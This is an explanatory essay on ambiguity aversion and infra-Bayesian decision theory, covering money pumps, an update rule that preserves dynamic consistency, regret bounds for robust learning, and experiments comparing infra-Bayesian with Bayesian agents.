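Converting to a fixed prior can therefore backfire. Suppose the agent prepares for the coin problem by becoming an expected-utility maximiser with a probability of 0.5 for the marble. After it settles that bet, someone unexpectedly offers it a ticket that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if there is a marble. The converted agent buys the ticket, for an expected gain of 0.05. The original agent would have refused, because its worst-case expected payoff from the ticket is a loss of 0.45. By the original agent's standard, converting gained it 0.1 in the coin problem but then led it to take on a much larger possible loss. If the agent had instead stopped itself from abandoning plans and changed nothing else, it would have gained the same 0.1 and refused the ticket.

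The agent could avoid this by choosing a prior for all the problems it will ever face, treated as one problem, but it would have to foresee them. Hill points out that dynamic consistency covers only the contingencies an agent envisages and plans for. This is a serious limit here, since a plan can't specify how to respond when someone answers a question the agent never expected to be answered.

Planning ahead can change how an ambiguity-averse investor behaves in financial markets. Dow and Werlang (1992) showed that such an investor, knowing the price of an asset, may refuse both to buy and to sell it over a wide range of prices, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) considers investors who instead submit limit orders, which are instructions to trade only if the price reaches a stated level. All of the ambiguity-averse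 investor's behaviour then looks like expected-utility maximisation.

To see why, suppose that she puts the expected value of a share anywhere from 40 to 60, and that its price is equally likely to be 45 or 55, whatever the share is worth. If she waits for the price, she does nothing, because buying at 45 and selling at 55 each have a worst case of −5. But if she places both orders in advance and the share's expected value is x, her expected gain is

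(x − 45)/2 + (55 − x)/2 = 5.

Her uncertainty about x cancels out. Someone with a single estimate of 50 would place the same orders. The hedge works only if she can't cancel an order after she sees the price.

Tossing a coin to choose between red and yellow protects the agent only if whoever fills the urn can't predict how the coin will land, and only if the agent is bound to accept the result.

Even when all of this is possible, planning by whole policies takes a lot of work. In *Instead of using a prior probability for events…*, a discussion about replacing single probabilities with ranges, a commenter points out that a Bayesian can judge independent trades one at a time, but an ambiguity-averse agent can't. A risk-averse Bayesian has a similar difficulty if the payoffs are in cash, but not if they are in utility.

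### An update that remembers the other branch

A rewrite that binds the agent to a list of actions is fragile, since the agent may need to revise its plan. The agent could stay more flexible by changing how it updates, so that its later comparisons agree with its original ranking of policies. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an update rule of this kind for infra-Bayesianism, which also judges policies by their worst case.

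Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the rule for a finite set of outcomes. Each prior becomes a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is a number. The pair gives a payoff function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent takes the lowest value over all its pairs. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent learns that an event L has happened, it changes each pair to

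(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The first part keeps only the probability that μ gave to outcomes in L, without scaling it back up to 1. The second part adds the expected payoff from the outcomes that the news has ruled out, using the payoffs g that the agent would have received in them. The agent then rescales all the pairs together so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change how it ranks its options.

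In the coin example, suppose that the agent planned to keep its bet after either answer, and has just heard that there is a match. A match had a probability of 1/2 under every prior. Before rescaling, its options are worth

- keeping the bet: q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5,
- taking the 0.4: 0.4/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.7 − 0.5q, which can be as low as 0.2.

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the bet. The term (1 − q)/2 is what it would have expected to win after a mismatch. Prior-by-prior updating drops this term, which removes the hedge. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the term, so it still compares whole policies, as it did before learning the answer.

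The rule also takes account of how well each prior predicted the news. Suppose one prior gave the news a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. The agent's current choice then affects its overall expected payoff fifty times as much under the first prior as under the second. Prior-by-prior updating removes this difference by scaling both probabilities up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler had described an equivalent rule in 1993. Infra-Bayesianism was new mainly in combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

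#### What the update gives up

The infra-Bayesian update achieves dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism, sometimes with surprising results. Suppose that after hearing about the match, the agent is unexpectedly offered a sure 0.9 for its bet on the fair coin. If it would have kept the bet after a mismatch, accepting is worth 0.45 + (1 − q)/2, which can be as low as 0.45, while keeping the bet is worth 0.5. The agent therefore turns down the 0.9, and would turn down any sure payment below the full prize of 1. But if it had known that 0.9 would be offered after either answer, it would have planned to accept both times.

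The agent refuses because its worst cases have changed. If the box is empty, the bet does badly after a match but would have done well after a mismatch, and the agent still counts that success.

The update also relies on a good plan for the branch that didn't occur, so the agent has to find the best policy before it updates. If the agent had planned to take the 0.4 after a mismatch, then after a match keeping the bet would have a worst case of 0.2, and the agent would take the 0.4 instead. Its choices would be consistent, but the policy would be worse than keeping the bet both times.

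Because g contains payoffs, the update also depends on the agent's goals. Two agents with the same priors and the same news can end up with different pairs because their goals differ. In expected utility theory, an agent can update its probabilities without considering its goals.

### What the learning results add

Infra-Bayesians use sets of priors because the truth may lie outside a learner's hypotheses, not because they prefer known odds. The introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* motivates the approach partly with a thought experiment about Dutch-booking Bayesians. An agent that treats a sequence as fair coin tosses can lose to a bookmaker who can predict it, even if the agent's probabilities are coherent.

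In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) examine how quickly an agent can learn when each hypothesis gives only a set of possible distributions for each action. Nature may choose any distribution in the set, and may change its choice in response to what the agent has done. One of their examples is a self-driving car that can partly predict other cars from physics and common driving habits, but can't put reliable odds on the quirks of individual drivers. They measure the agent's regret, which here means the gap between its total reward and what it could have guaranteed itself had it known the right hypothesis from the start.

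For some problems in which rewards depend linearly on the agent's choices and the outcomes, they prove that regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, falling by about a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in T. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis also benefits when the world is more favourable than it had to assume, because its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest reward guaranteed by any true hypothesis.

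That answers the worry that a worst-case agent can never take advantage of a friendly environment. But the agent can earn far less than the best action would have, because regret here compares its earnings only with what it could have guaranteed. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also takes an impractical amount of computation.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case. The agent repeatedly picks a point in a ball and observes an outcome in another ball, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome through linear equations. A simple version of the learner tracks which average outcomes its observations support and picks the action with the best worst case among them. It expands this set when an outcome surprises it. The learner needn't discover possibilities that nature never uses, because they don't add to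 its regret. The full algorithm keeps regret to about √T and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for simple problems. With a single prior, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They also gave it two slot machines, one with a chance of paying out known to be between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. It always picked the machine with the higher range, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of them picked the other machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have made the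 same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent, so this test is weak evidence that worst-case reasoning does better.

Another experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback. One slot machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better machine could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, whereas each Bayesian agent did. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

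| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian that expected such worlds, as one would expect from the minimax theorem if risky worlds are the least favourable case. When nearly all the worlds were safe, the same caution led to about a hundred times the Bayesian's median regret.

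None of these experiments tests the update on a money pump. The implementation handles only problems in which each round is independent of the others, and Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step planning to later work. A more relevant test would present the agent with the coin and the box, tell it whether there was a match, and check whether it kept its bet.

### Would it do better to drop the aversion altogether?

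If vulnerability to money pumps is a sign of irrationality, as Elga and Gustafsson assume, an agent that can rewrite itself should remove its ambiguity aversion instead of keeping it and adding safeguards. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* also challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion is desirable for making good decisions.

Critics also argue from the minimax theorem. If an agent planned its whole life as one policy, and could randomise and commit, its choices would fit a single prior. Its ambiguity aversion would then affect only which prior that was, by selecting the probabilities that were worst for its goals. This looks like wishful thinking in reverse, since whether a box holds a marble doesn't depend on whether the agent wants one. Critics argue that an agent that noticed this would stop assuming the worst and choose its prior on the evidence.

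A defender can reply that sometimes the evidence doesn't favour any particular prior. Savage's axioms don't select one either, so an expected-utility maximiser that knows nothing about the box may give the marble any probability. If the choice is partly arbitrary, the agent may reasonably prefer a prior that leads to the best guarantee. This reply works better against someone who accepts Savage's permissive view than against someone who thinks evidence always determines a correct probability, such as one half for the marble.

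The agent also has no reason, by its own standard, to give up the maxmin rule. If it rewrites itself to follow its best policy, it already achieves the highest worst-case expected payoff available, so no replacement can improve on that. To persuade it to change, a critic would have to appeal to something other than worst-case payoffs. Likewise, an expected-utility maximiser never gains, by its own standard, from becoming ambiguity-averse.

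The outcome may therefore depend on why the agent uses the maxmin rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard a set of priors as a model an agent builds to help it think. If the agent adopted the rule only to get good results on average, it should drop the rule if it finds one that does better, as it might after many rounds in the mostly safe worlds. If it cares about the guarantee for its own sake, higher average rewards give it no reason to change.
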